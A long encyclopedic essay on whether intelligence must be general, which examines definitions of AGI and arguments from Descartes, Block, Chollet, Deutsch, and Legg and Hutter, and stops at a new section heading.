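# Must an intelligence be general? Generality, competence and the definition of AGI

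## What is being asked when an intelligence is judged by its competences

In the study of intelligence, generality is the range of tasks at which a person, an animal or a machine is competent. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how generality relates to intelligence. Some hold that something that does only one task well is not intelligent. Others would call it intelligent at that task and say there is no further question of whether it is intelligent. The dispute also bears on the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which has no agreed definition.

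A chess program might beat every human player but be unable to do anything else, while a ten-year-old might play chess badly but be able to learn almost any game someone taught her. Which is more intelligent depends on what we are comparing, and four terms help to specify that.

A competence is a reliable ability to succeed at tasks of a given kind under normal conditions. The program is competent at chess, but the child is not, even if she once beats her uncle, because a single win does not make her reliable. Nobody concludes that a program is bad at chess because its computer has no power, since those conditions are not normal. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of a server left in the desert, and compares anyone who called it incompetent there to a dolphin blaming humans for their poor skills in the sea.

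A domain is a group of tasks that an assessor treats as one kind, such as chess or cybersecurity. Its boundaries are partly conventional. The program covers the whole domain if the domain is chess, but only a small part of it if the domain is board games. Generality is the spread of competence over tasks, and it can be wide even when each competence is modest, as is roughly true of the child. Transfer happens when learning one task causes improvement at another. A child who knows chess will probably pick up checkers faster, since she already understands taking turns and looking ahead. Improvement at both games that comes only from her growing older does not count as transfer.

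The program in the example resembles Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) observe in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue "cannot even play checkers".

The question is pressing now because philosophers are debating whether existing language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) already have general intelligence, for instance in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. These models are often called "jagged" because they have both very strong and very weak competences. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) contrasts AI gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad with occasional failures at elementary-school problems.

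### Three questions in one

Someone who points at Deep Blue and asks "but is it intelligent?" may be asking any of three things.

The question may be a conceptual one about whether "intelligent" entails "general". If it does, Deep Blue was never intelligent, and no further victory at chess could have changed that. Experiments cannot settle this question, so people argue from cases and from how they want to use the word "intelligence". Deep Blue is a difficult case for both sides. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, its programmers did not store a good move for every position, because there are too many positions and because moves chosen by programmers who were not chess champions could not have beaten Kasparov. Instead, the machine computed consequences that its makers could not foresee. Those who deny that it was intelligent have to explain why this was not enough, while those who think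 it was intelligent have to explain how it differs from a pocket calculator, which also outperforms its makers.

The evidential question is what success in one domain shows about a system whose breadth is unknown. The question remains even for someone who thinks intelligence need not be general. In people, a good score on one mental test is some evidence of good scores on others, because scores tend to rise and fall together across a population (psychologists summarize this pattern with a statistical variable called the general factor, or *g*). Whether the same inference works for a machine has to be investigated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it does not work for IQ tests, because solving the puzzles on such tests may go along with wider abilities in humans but not in a language model.

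Success on a test also does not always show the competence the test is named after. The Yale Review describes a neural network, reported in 2018, that classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions but not beside benign ones, so part of the network's accuracy came from detecting them.

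Another question is how much breadth a system must have to be classified as AGI. The answer is partly a decision. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people lack a common definition because they value different things. One of their examples is whether physical tasks should count, which measurement cannot settle. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, is relaxed about the vagueness, noting that biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. That is a fair reply on behalf of researchers, but it helps less when someone announces that AGI has arrived and a listener wants to know what that means.

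People confuse these three questions in both directions. Some argue from a classification to a conceptual claim: "It cannot play checkers, so it is not AGI, so it is not really intelligent." The last step follows only for someone who already believes that intelligence must be general. The argument "It earned a gold medal in mathematics, so it is intelligent, so it is a general intelligence" may fail on the evidential question, because it relies on the assumption that a system that can win the medal also has broad competence. Almost any combination of answers to the three questions is possible. For example, a person could consistently hold that Deep Blue was intelligent, that its chess was no evidence about anything else, and that the label AGI should wait for a machine that can do every job a human can.

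### Doing a task and being able to learn it

The case for calling the child general rests mostly on games that she cannot play yet but could learn. Being able to do a task is different from being able to learn it, and a system can have much of one ability and little of the other. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a bee, which builds hives, and a beaver, which builds dams. Neither can learn to build what the other builds, while a human who watches them can learn to build both. If we counted only present performance, a human who had never built a hive or a dam would rank below both animals at construction.

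Counting what a system can learn requires a definition of learning. Engineers could load a checkers program onto the computer that runs the chess program. If that counted as learning, an empty laptop would be extremely general, because people can install almost any program on it. Goertzel distinguishes narrow systems from humans by who does the adapting. He writes that people must usually reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system after even a small change of context or task, whereas humans adjust themselves and carry knowledge from one setting to another. What a system can learn also depends on how much time and teaching it gets. The ten-year-old may need an afternoon to learn checkers and years to play Go respectably, so she "can learn almost any game" only if she gets plenty of both.

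Definitions of AGI differ in whether they emphasize learning or doing. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, emphasizes acquiring new skills efficiently and transferring knowledge between settings. OpenAI's charter instead emphasizes doing, since its standard is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues map such definitions on two axes, one running from learning to doing and the other from a universal range of tasks to a human-centered one. The map appears in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

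### What "fully general" can mean

That range needs stating whenever someone calls a system "fully general", because the phrase has at least three meanings.

Generality can mean competence at every computable task, meaning every task for which some step-by-step procedure would produce the answer with enough time and memory. This includes calculations that would take longer than the sun will last.

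Generality can mean competence at every task up to some difficulty. This sense requires a scale of difficulty and a cut-off, and a fairly weak system might qualify. A child who could manage every game that requires thinking only one move ahead would be fully general over those games but would still lose at chess.

Or it can mean competence at every task humans can do. This standard depends heavily on whether "humans" means a typical adult, the best specialist in each field, or everyone together. Whichever is chosen, it leaves out many abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, for example, that no human can detect electrical fields in water or talk with dolphins by echolocation. A machine that did cover the human range would probably far exceed human level at some tasks, as computers already do in arithmetic, so Goertzel prefers to call it "human-capable" rather than "human-level".

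Each of these also has two versions, one about what a system can do now and one about what it could learn to do. A newborn is far from fully general over human tasks if judged by what it can do today, but much closer if judged by what it could learn in thirty years.

With so many senses available, people can agree on most of the facts and still contradict each other. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence only seems general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. The Decoder also reports Hassabis's objection that people who argue this way confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. If he is right, at least part of the disagreement is over which range of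 tasks "general" should cover.

### How "general" got into the name

The wish for generality is much older than the term AGI. Human-level intelligence was already an aim of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of artificial intelligence (AI) its name. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on generality but could not produce a written version that satisfied him. In 1986 he published a postscript instead, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he wrote that AI programs' lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and in 1971, and was still obvious.

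McCarthy described several signs that AI programs lacked generality. A small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the whole thing, starting with its data structures. Nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could consult. MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill, but it could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues had tried to find one method for every domain. Their General Problem Solver treated solving a problem as transforming one expression into another under fixed rules. McCarthy judged it unsuccessful as a general solver because problems do not, in general, take that form. He hoped for a logical language in which a fact, once written down, could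 serve any purpose. This is generality of knowledge, which is not quite the same as breadth of competence, though a program whose knowledge fits only one use is unlikely to be competent at much else.

The famous successes then came from specialized machines. By 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "narrow AI" for systems that perform a specific function at human level or better, so "narrow" described the range of a system's tasks rather than how well it performed them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), that the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought that work on single tasks such as chess had lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that sorted colleagues into those doing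 meaningful work and those wasting their time. She points out that many of the narrow projects later helped the field to advance.

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud was worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the military balance. He used the term for systems that at least equal the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used almost anywhere that industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. His test was whether they could replace people, and they did not have to be conscious or have any competence beyond what their use required.

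Gubrud's usage did not spread, and others later coined the term independently. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". He asked friends for something less controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told MIRI, an AI research institute, that he had found the old title too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He liked that the new title echoed the psychologists' general factor, but he had reservations about "general" because he thought no real-world intelligence would ever be totally general. Goertzel, who did most to popularize the term, therefore never used it to mean competence at every computable task.

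The idea behind the discarded title survived. Bostrom and Yudkowsky introduce AGI as the emerging term for "real" AI and report a growing consensus that generality is what existing systems lack. Under that description, a label for one kind of AI has started to serve as a test of whether something is properly AI. This is the same slide from classification to concept.

### Two positions

Much of the argument is between two positions. The inseparability claim is that nothing counts as intelligent unless it is general. People who hold it regard success in a single domain as skill, and reserve the word "intelligence" for whatever allows a system to cope with tasks its makers never planned for. The AI researcher François Chollet has a well-known related definition, which defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The domain-by-domain view is that assessors should examine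 an AI system separately in each domain, without judging its generality either beforehand or overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold a similar view. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and deny that anyone can reduce this to a single quantity without arbitrary choices.

The inseparability claim answers the conceptual question, while the domain-by-domain view is advice about assessment and would suit an assessor with no opinion on what intelligence is. On the inseparability claim, Deep Blue played superb chess without intelligence. An assessor who takes machines one domain at a time would record superb chess and no checkers, without judging whether Deep Blue was intelligent. The two views are not exact opposites, and one can reject both by granting that Deep Blue was intelligent at chess and still wanting an overall measure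 of breadth.

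## The argument that a narrow skill is not intelligence

### Descartes on reason as a universal instrument

The inseparability claim is much older than computers. In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes asked how anyone could tell a human being from a machine that had a human body and imitated human actions as well as possible. He proposed two tests, the first of which is conversation. A machine might utter words, and even cry out that it is hurt when someone touches it in a certain place, but Descartes thought it could never vary its words enough to reply sensibly to whatever people said in front of it.

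The second test covers action in general, and the inseparability claim comes from it. Descartes allowed that a machine might do many things as well as people, or better. But he argued that it would fail at others, and that those failures would show that even its successes came from the arrangement of its parts (its "organs") and not from knowledge. He called reason "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement for each action. Life presents too many kinds of occasion for any machine, in practice, to have an arrangement for each.

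Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals. Many of them outdo us at certain actions but show no skill at others. A clock also keeps time better than we can, and nobody credits it with reason. If an animal's better performance proved that it had a mind, he argued, the animal would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. This inference works only if reason is a single ability that improves performance at everything. Someone who thinks a mind consists of many separate abilities would expect an animal with a mind to beat us at some tasks and lose at others. So Descartes assumes that reason is unified, and he needs an argument for that.

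Inferring a lack of reason from failure could also count against humans, since animals beat us at some things. Descartes could answer that reason is available on every occasion but doesn't always succeed. A person who has never mended a chair can at least look at the break and try something, which a clock can't do. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the test harder to apply, because the observer can't just count failures and has to judge whether a failed attempt had any thought behind it.

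Descartes called a machine with enough arrangements "morally impossible", an older phrase meaning impossible for all practical purposes. He did not claim that such a machine was a contradiction, which leaves open what we should think of one if it did exist.

### Block's machine with a stored reply to everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a lookup table for conversation. He was arguing against an idea people draw from the Turing test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone types. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not the quality that one person has more of than another.

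English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations could fit into an hour of typing. Block supposes that a large team lists all of those in which at least one party talks sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for an hour on any subject. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any clever pun it produces to the programmer who thought of it.

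By Block's rough estimate, the list would contain about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute such a claim. A critic could define intelligence in a way that excludes the machine. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially as a problem gets longer. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition concedes his main point, that the inner workings matter as well as the behavior.

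He also gives an example that doesn't require an impossible library. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. We learn nothing about Jones's own intelligence from these games, because they reflect only the grandmasters' intelligence.

Block is often cited alongside Descartes in this debate, but his machine is not narrow. It can talk about anything, and he extends the idea to a robot that acts sensibly in every situation a person could meet. The robot has the full "diversity of organs" that Descartes thought no machine could have, yet Block holds that it has no intelligence. If he is right, breadth is not enough for intelligence. On his view, the way the machine gets its answers disqualifies it, and narrowness in a machine like the clock is at most a symptom of the same fault. Ben-Yami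 (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but blames its linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes, so this verdict does not depend on the machine's range either.

*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025) provides some evidence that ordinary people share Block's interest in how a success comes about. Bigelow and Ullman taught online participants a simple programming language, then showed them pairs of programs steering an agent through the same maze and asked which program was better. In some pairs, both programs made exactly the same moves and hit the same wall, but one would have solved many more mazes than the other. Across three tasks with 598 participants, people tended to favor the program that would solve more mazes, without being told to. Because participants judged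 which program was "better", the result does not settle how people use the word "intelligent". The breadth they valued was also limited to a single domain, solving mazes.

### Chollet on skill that someone has bought

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raises the same suspicion from an engineering perspective. He wanted a measure that would help researchers build more flexible systems, and he thought scores on particular tasks were misleading them. He argues that developers can raise these scores without making the system more flexible, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

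His example of the second is a hypothetical program, close to Block's machine, that stores every situation it has met along with the right response and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough data it could master any video game, but it would never get better at dealing with situations unlike its data. He also cites a real system, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of the public being able to play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to win. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

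Chollet suggests that people are easily impressed by a chess machine because skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would also have let them learn many other things. A machine may have reached the same level without that ability. Chollet concludes that skill at a task can never demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

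His definition therefore concerns the acquiring. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at tasks that hold some surprise. Without the weights, the formula is:

intelligence over a scope = the average, over the tasks in the scope, of skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The *scope* is the set of tasks the assessor averages over. She also weights each task by how much skill at it matters, so choosing the scope includes a value judgment.

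The other terms measure the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it, a standard idea from the theory of computation. H(S) is the length of S, the shortest program that does the task well enough. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can draw on some other material X, and it may be much smaller than H(S).

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before any training:

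P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S)

A system that starts out with the whole solution has priors of 1. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.

*Experience* is the relevant information that training offers, summed over the steps and again divided by H(S). Only information that is new to the system counts, so slow learners accumulate more experience and score lower. Suppose a fast learner absorbs everything it needs from a course in ten steps, and a slow one takes a hundred. The fast learner's experience stops growing after ten steps, while the slow learner's includes all hundred because the material was still new to it.

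*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when we have the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training:

GD = H(S | training solution, initial system) ÷ H(S)

If the simplest program that works in training also works in the test, the difficulty is zero. Chollet illustrates the opposite case with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero". The rule fails in the test, where the right answer for a point at −0.1 is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the answer of the nearer one would have succeeded.

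Some invented numbers show how the terms work together. Two learners reach the same skill, which we can set at 1. Both have priors of 0.2 and face a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The fast one needs experience of 0.8 and scores 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.6. The slow one needs experience of 2.8 and scores 0.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.2. A third system has the complete solution built in. Its priors are 1 and its generalization difficulty is 0, so it scores 0 however well it performs. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might receive, which lowers the score of a system that reaches the required skill only sometimes. Nobody can calculate the length of a shortest program in general, so any practical use needs an approximation.)

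This definition makes precise the suspicion about skill that comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data, but it doesn't prove anything about the concept of intelligence. Chollet expressly presents it as a useful definition for research, not the one true definition. The imaginary dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) contains a sensible reservation: efficient learning is surely one way intelligence shows itself, but it is doubtful that such a broad notion reduces to it.

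The formula also has less to do with breadth than readers tend to assume, because it averages over whatever scope the assessor picks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) infers from the definition that to be more intelligent is to be more *generally* intelligent, because greater intelligence could be used to acquire a broader range of skills. But a program that could learn any variant of chess from two or three games, including variants with new pieces or a differently shaped board, and could learn nothing else, would score very high over the scope of chess variants and close to zero over the scope of human tasks. The definition permits both scores and does not make either of them the program's real intelligence.

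### The shared argument, premise by premise

The following argument is a reconstruction of what someone needs to get from the examples of Descartes, Block and Chollet to the inseparability claim. The three had different aims, and none of them gives the argument in exactly this form.

1. A system can succeed at a task because its makers or its training prepared it for that task, without having any intelligence of its own.
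2. So success at tasks for which a system was ready in advance does not show that it is intelligent.
3. What shows intelligence is success at problems for which neither makers nor training had prepared the system.
4. A system that can solve unforeseen problems of one kind can solve unforeseen problems of every kind.
5. So a system whose successes all lie in one domain is not intelligent.

The clock, the copied chess moves and the stored conversations make the first premise hard to deny. The premise doesn't rule out intelligence in every machine, even though every machine owes its abilities to somebody, because preparation counts against a success only when someone has prepared the particular answer. Block argues that if engineers ever give a machine general principles of learning and problem solving, the resulting intelligence will be the machine's own, just as ours is our own and not our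 parents'.

Deep Blue is hard to classify by that standard, because its makers had stored some opening and endgame moves but it found the others by searching ahead during play. Chollet nevertheless places it at the extreme of systems that consist entirely of built-in knowledge, and he thinks a program that merely encodes its engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The comparison seems unfair to Deep Blue, since ink does not work out consequences that the writer missed. Chollet still has a serious point, because Deep Blue's search procedure applied to every legal position, so even a position that had never occurred before required nothing new from the machine. Deep Blue therefore satisfies the third premise every time it plays if "unforeseen" means only that nobody has seen the situation before, but it probably never does if the word means that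 the system's existing procedure is inadequate and it has to find another. Defenders of the argument need the stricter meaning to exclude Deep Blue, as they intended.

The second premise has a different kind of gap, because what a success shows about a system does not settle what the system is. A student who sits an exam with the answers in her pocket has not shown that she understands the subject, but she may still understand it. Descartes tries to close the gap by pointing to failures at other tasks, which he takes as positive evidence that reason is absent. As we saw, that depends on treating reason as one instrument.

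The third premise is the most attractive part of the argument, and it is usefully weaker than Chollet's definition. For example, a judge who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury acquires no new skills, so she may do badly on a measure of skill acquisition. But if she can still reason through an unfamiliar case in an afternoon, most people would call that intelligence, and it counts as intelligence under the third premise.

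The argument introduces breadth across domains only in its fourth premise, and nothing in the examples supports that premise. The program that learns chess variants is a counterexample, because it learns to win under rules that nobody prepared it for but has no competence outside chess. The clock is equally confined to one domain, but unlike the chess program, it cannot go beyond its preparation, even to cope with a change in the length of the hour.

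Chollet's own scale of generalization has a place for such systems. Between handling new examples of a familiar task and handling entirely new tasks, he describes a middle level, "flexibility", at which a system copes with surprises across one broad category of activity. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would be at this level. He reserves the word "intelligence" for the highest level, which covers wholly unfamiliar tasks over a wide range. This is a legitimate choice of definition, but the facts he cites about producing skill with training data or built-in knowledge don't require it. They would be the same if he also called the middle level intelligence.

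A defender of the claim that nothing is intelligent unless it is general can reply that the boundaries of a domain are conventional. If each chess variant counts as a separate task, the chess learner is general in a small way. This is true, but it rescues the claim by making it much weaker. The claim then requires only competence over some range of unforeseen situations, however closely related, and no longer requires a chess player to do mathematics or Deep Blue to play checkers.

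### Savants and specialized animals

Savants are people with one exceptional skill, such as naming the weekday of any date, who have serious difficulties in much of the rest of life. Whether they are good evidence that intelligence can be narrow depends on the method behind the skill. Block mentions the mnemonist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria made famous. Someone with a memory like that could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that brilliant philosophers had written, but we would credit the philosophers. A savant who had memorized a table of dates would be in the same position. But if he has noticed how leap years shift the weekday and can use this to work out dates in a century he never practiced, he is solving problems he wasn't prepared for. It would be strange to stop calling this intelligent on learning that he cannot manage money, because his trouble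 with money has no bearing on how he found the weekday. Failures elsewhere help us guess at his method only when we don't already know it.

This case does not refute the inseparability claim, though, because savants are less narrow than they seem. Most of them can talk, recognize their relatives and find their way around a house. A defender can argue, as Chollet does about human chess, that the savant was not born with the calendar skill and so must have acquired it through a wider ability to learn.

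Animals are a better test, since a specialized animal may have no wider ability in reserve. Chollet himself points out that people do not consider the octopus intelligent for its camouflage, even though the camouflage is complex and highly adaptable. He argues that we recognize intelligence only in behavior that resembles ours, such as language and tool use. If he is right, our reluctance to call the camouflage intelligent is poor evidence for the inseparability claim, because we may be reacting to its strangeness and not its narrowness. The beaver that can build dams but not hives is more familiar. Suppose one met a kind of leak that no beaver had ever faced, and stopped it with a plastic sheet after trying several other things. We would probably call that intelligent even though the beaver could not build a hive.

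A stronger defence appeals to what real domains are like. Unforeseen problems are not confined to the boundaries an assessor has drawn. A driver may have to interpret a police officer's gestures, judge the depth of water on a road, or realize that a child may follow a rolling ball. Coping with all of this requires knowing a good deal about people, water and children. On this view, a system confined to driving will sooner or later meet a driving problem it can't solve, so lasting competence in an open domain requires breadth.

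This seems right about driving and housework, but it is much less convincing about chess, because the rules limit the situations a player can face. Even in open domains, the argument requires only as much breadth as the domain demands. A good driver needs some knowledge of children but no organic chemistry. The argument therefore gives us a reason to expect intelligent systems in open domains to be fairly broad, but not a reason to deny intelligence to a system that has all the breadth its own domain requires.

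### Must generality be established first?

Some people draw a stronger practical rule from the inseparability claim: none of a system's successes should count as intelligence until someone has shown that the system is general. But nobody can observe generality directly. We learn that a person is versatile by watching her cook, argue, repair a bicycle and so on. If none of these performances may count until we know that she is versatile, we can never learn that she is.

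We could avoid the circle by recording each performance as a success, leaving open whether it was intelligent, and calling all of them intelligent once the list is long enough. But the long list then has to show that the successes did not merely echo someone else's thinking, and Block's robot could produce a list of any length. Someone who accepts Block's verdict must therefore check how the system produced the individual successes. Once she has done that, she already knows whether a given performance was such an echo, and it is unclear why she should have to wait for the rest of the list.

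The other way out is to infer generality from something besides a count of successes. There are two obvious candidates, and one is the ability to learn, which Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), tries to test. Each task is a puzzle with colored grids. The test-taker sees about three worked examples, has to work out the rule, and then constructs the answer to a new case. Neither the test-taker nor its developers should know the test puzzles in advance, so that nobody can acquire the skill by preparing for those puzzles. This is a real improvement on counting wins at chess, but the results are still particular successes at one kind of puzzle, and they don't show how far the learning ability reaches beyond it. Chollet accepts this when he asks designers of such tests to establish statistically how well their results predict success at real-world tasks. That research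 can't come before competences in other domains, because it has to examine them.

The second candidate is the system's internal structure. Participants in the maze study inferred breadth from structure, and they needed only a single run because they could read the whole program. Bigelow and Ullman note that engineers who study language models usually cannot read the program that drives the behavior. Even with access, they would need to know what to look for. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes twenty-three structural requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that good benchmark results are no evidence that a system meets them. One requirement is that a system's symbols connect to something in the world beyond other symbols.

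Bakshi admits that human intelligence is the only example we have, and tries to keep only the requirements that any general intelligence would have to meet, which is hard to judge from one case. Block gives another reason for caution by imagining Martians who behave just as we do, publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, but process information quite differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument shows that some inner workings rule out intelligence, but not how many kinds might allow it. An engineer could therefore reject a system that turned out to be a giant table of stored replies, but would need more than the absence of such a table to conclude that a system was general.

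### If generality is all or nothing

The rule would be much easier to apply if generality did not come in degrees, because one success of the right kind could then prove that a system was general.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a view like this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks the ability that matters is creating explanations, and that anyone who has it can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. In his view, humans have this ability and other known animals do not. He compares it to other systems that become universal in a sudden jump, such as numerals. A system that needs a new symbol for each larger size eventually runs out of symbols. Ten digits, with the rule that a digit's place determines its value, are enough to write every whole number, and the rule makes all of them available at once. People differ in memory and speed, on this view, but they can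 extend both with paper and computers, and there is no other limit on what they can understand. An artificial general intelligence in Deutsch's sense would differ in kind from every program that cannot create explanations.

The numerals show that some abilities work this way, but not that explaining is one of them. We can prove that place notation can represent every number because we know exactly how numbers and digits relate, and nobody has a comparable account of how minds arrive at explanations. Being able to understand an explanation is also different from being able to find it. With a notebook and enough patience, someone might follow every step of a theory she would never have thought of herself. So even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand in principle, his claim does very little to predict which problems a given person or machine will solve, which is what an assessor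 usually wants to know.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI, makes a similar claim. He holds that a mind either has general intelligence or doesn't, that almost all humans have it, and that only limited resources keep them from being superintelligent. He argues partly from the idea that human thought can represent any computation, and partly from our ability to understand animals. If minds were only collections of special tricks, he argues, we should sometimes see an octopus carry out a successful plan that we are fundamentally unable to understand. But we can always work out what the animal was doing and why. He takes this as a sign that our own minds have no such gaps.

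The argument is interesting but fragile. If an animal did something beyond our understanding, we might not recognize it as a plan, and would put it down to instinct or luck. People also usefully compare species, and versions of language models, as more or less intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a thing either has intelligence or lacks it. Chollet denies that general intelligence is binary. He thinks it varies with the range of tasks, how efficiently the system learns them, and how much novelty they contain. As a compromise, universality could have a sharp threshold while the abilities underneath it improve smoothly, just as water boils at a definite temperature although the kettle heats up gradually. But then a system just below the threshold might be almost as competent as one just above it, and crossing it would matter less than Deutsch and Ruthenis suppose.

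Ruthenis himself makes the more damaging point against the rule that generality comes first. He considers a test in which developers train an AI on everything people knew up to some date and then see whether it can make the discoveries of the following years. If the period is short, the discoveries may only require combining two known ideas from distant fields, which a system with all of human knowledge could do without true originality. If the period is long, say from 1940 to 2020, most humans would fail too, and he counts them as general. A suitable period may exist in between, but he does not know how to find it. He concludes that behavior alone cannot clearly separate a weak general intelligence from a very capable system that is not general, and that people would need advanced tools for looking inside the system. On his version of the all-or-nothing view, then, an assessor has to return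 to examining internal structure, still without knowing what to look for.

Ruthenis bases his claim that humans are general on introspection, his theoretical argument, and the fact that people have not yet met anything they cannot model. A more ordinary reason is that humans turned out to be able to do science, though their ancestors had no use for it. Their successes in physics, chemistry and biology are good evidence, and people recognized them as intelligent work long before anyone had settled whether the human mind is general.

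## What full generality would be and whether anything has it

People's success at science does not show that they are fully general, and some prominent researchers deny that they are general at all. The most exact proposal defines full generality over all computable tasks.

### A score over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be anything that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. In each round, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment, then acts. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Since the environment determines what earns reward, almost any task can be described this way.

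In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change her guess. An agent that always guesses one head does as well as possible with fair coins but may do badly with biased ones.

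The definition also has to specify how quickly an agent must learn. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by allowing only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Some of these environments give most of their reward early and others give it late, so the timing is part of the task.

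They also restrict the range to computable environments, because no computer could run a test in any other kind. Infinitely many remain, so these cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite total. The weight of each depends on K, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces the environment's behavior:

intelligence of an agent = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward

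Each extra digit halves the weight. In the following example, with invented numbers, a specialist masters the simplest of three environments and a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |

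The specialist wins, even though the definition mentions a wide range of environments. Even with more environments, an agent that earned 0.5 everywhere could at best tie with the specialist, because the weights of all environments add up to at most 1. But if the specialist's one environment is the third instead of the first, its score falls to 0.125 and the generalist wins easily.

Real specialists are more like the second case. A program for the rules of chess is far longer than three digits. If it took 1,000, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10^301, and Deep Blue would gain almost nothing from it however well it played. Complex environments may still matter as a group, because there are so many, but a system confined to one of them scores close to zero. A specialist does well on the measure only if it has mastered something nearly trivial. Legg and Hutter would welcome Deep Blue's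 low score. They remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

They favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this argument, which certainly has a gap. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it does not follow that success in simple environments should count for more. The weights make better sense as the expectations of someone who has no idea where the agent will end up and thinks simple environments are more likely. But assessors usually have some idea of where a system will be used.

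### The choice of language

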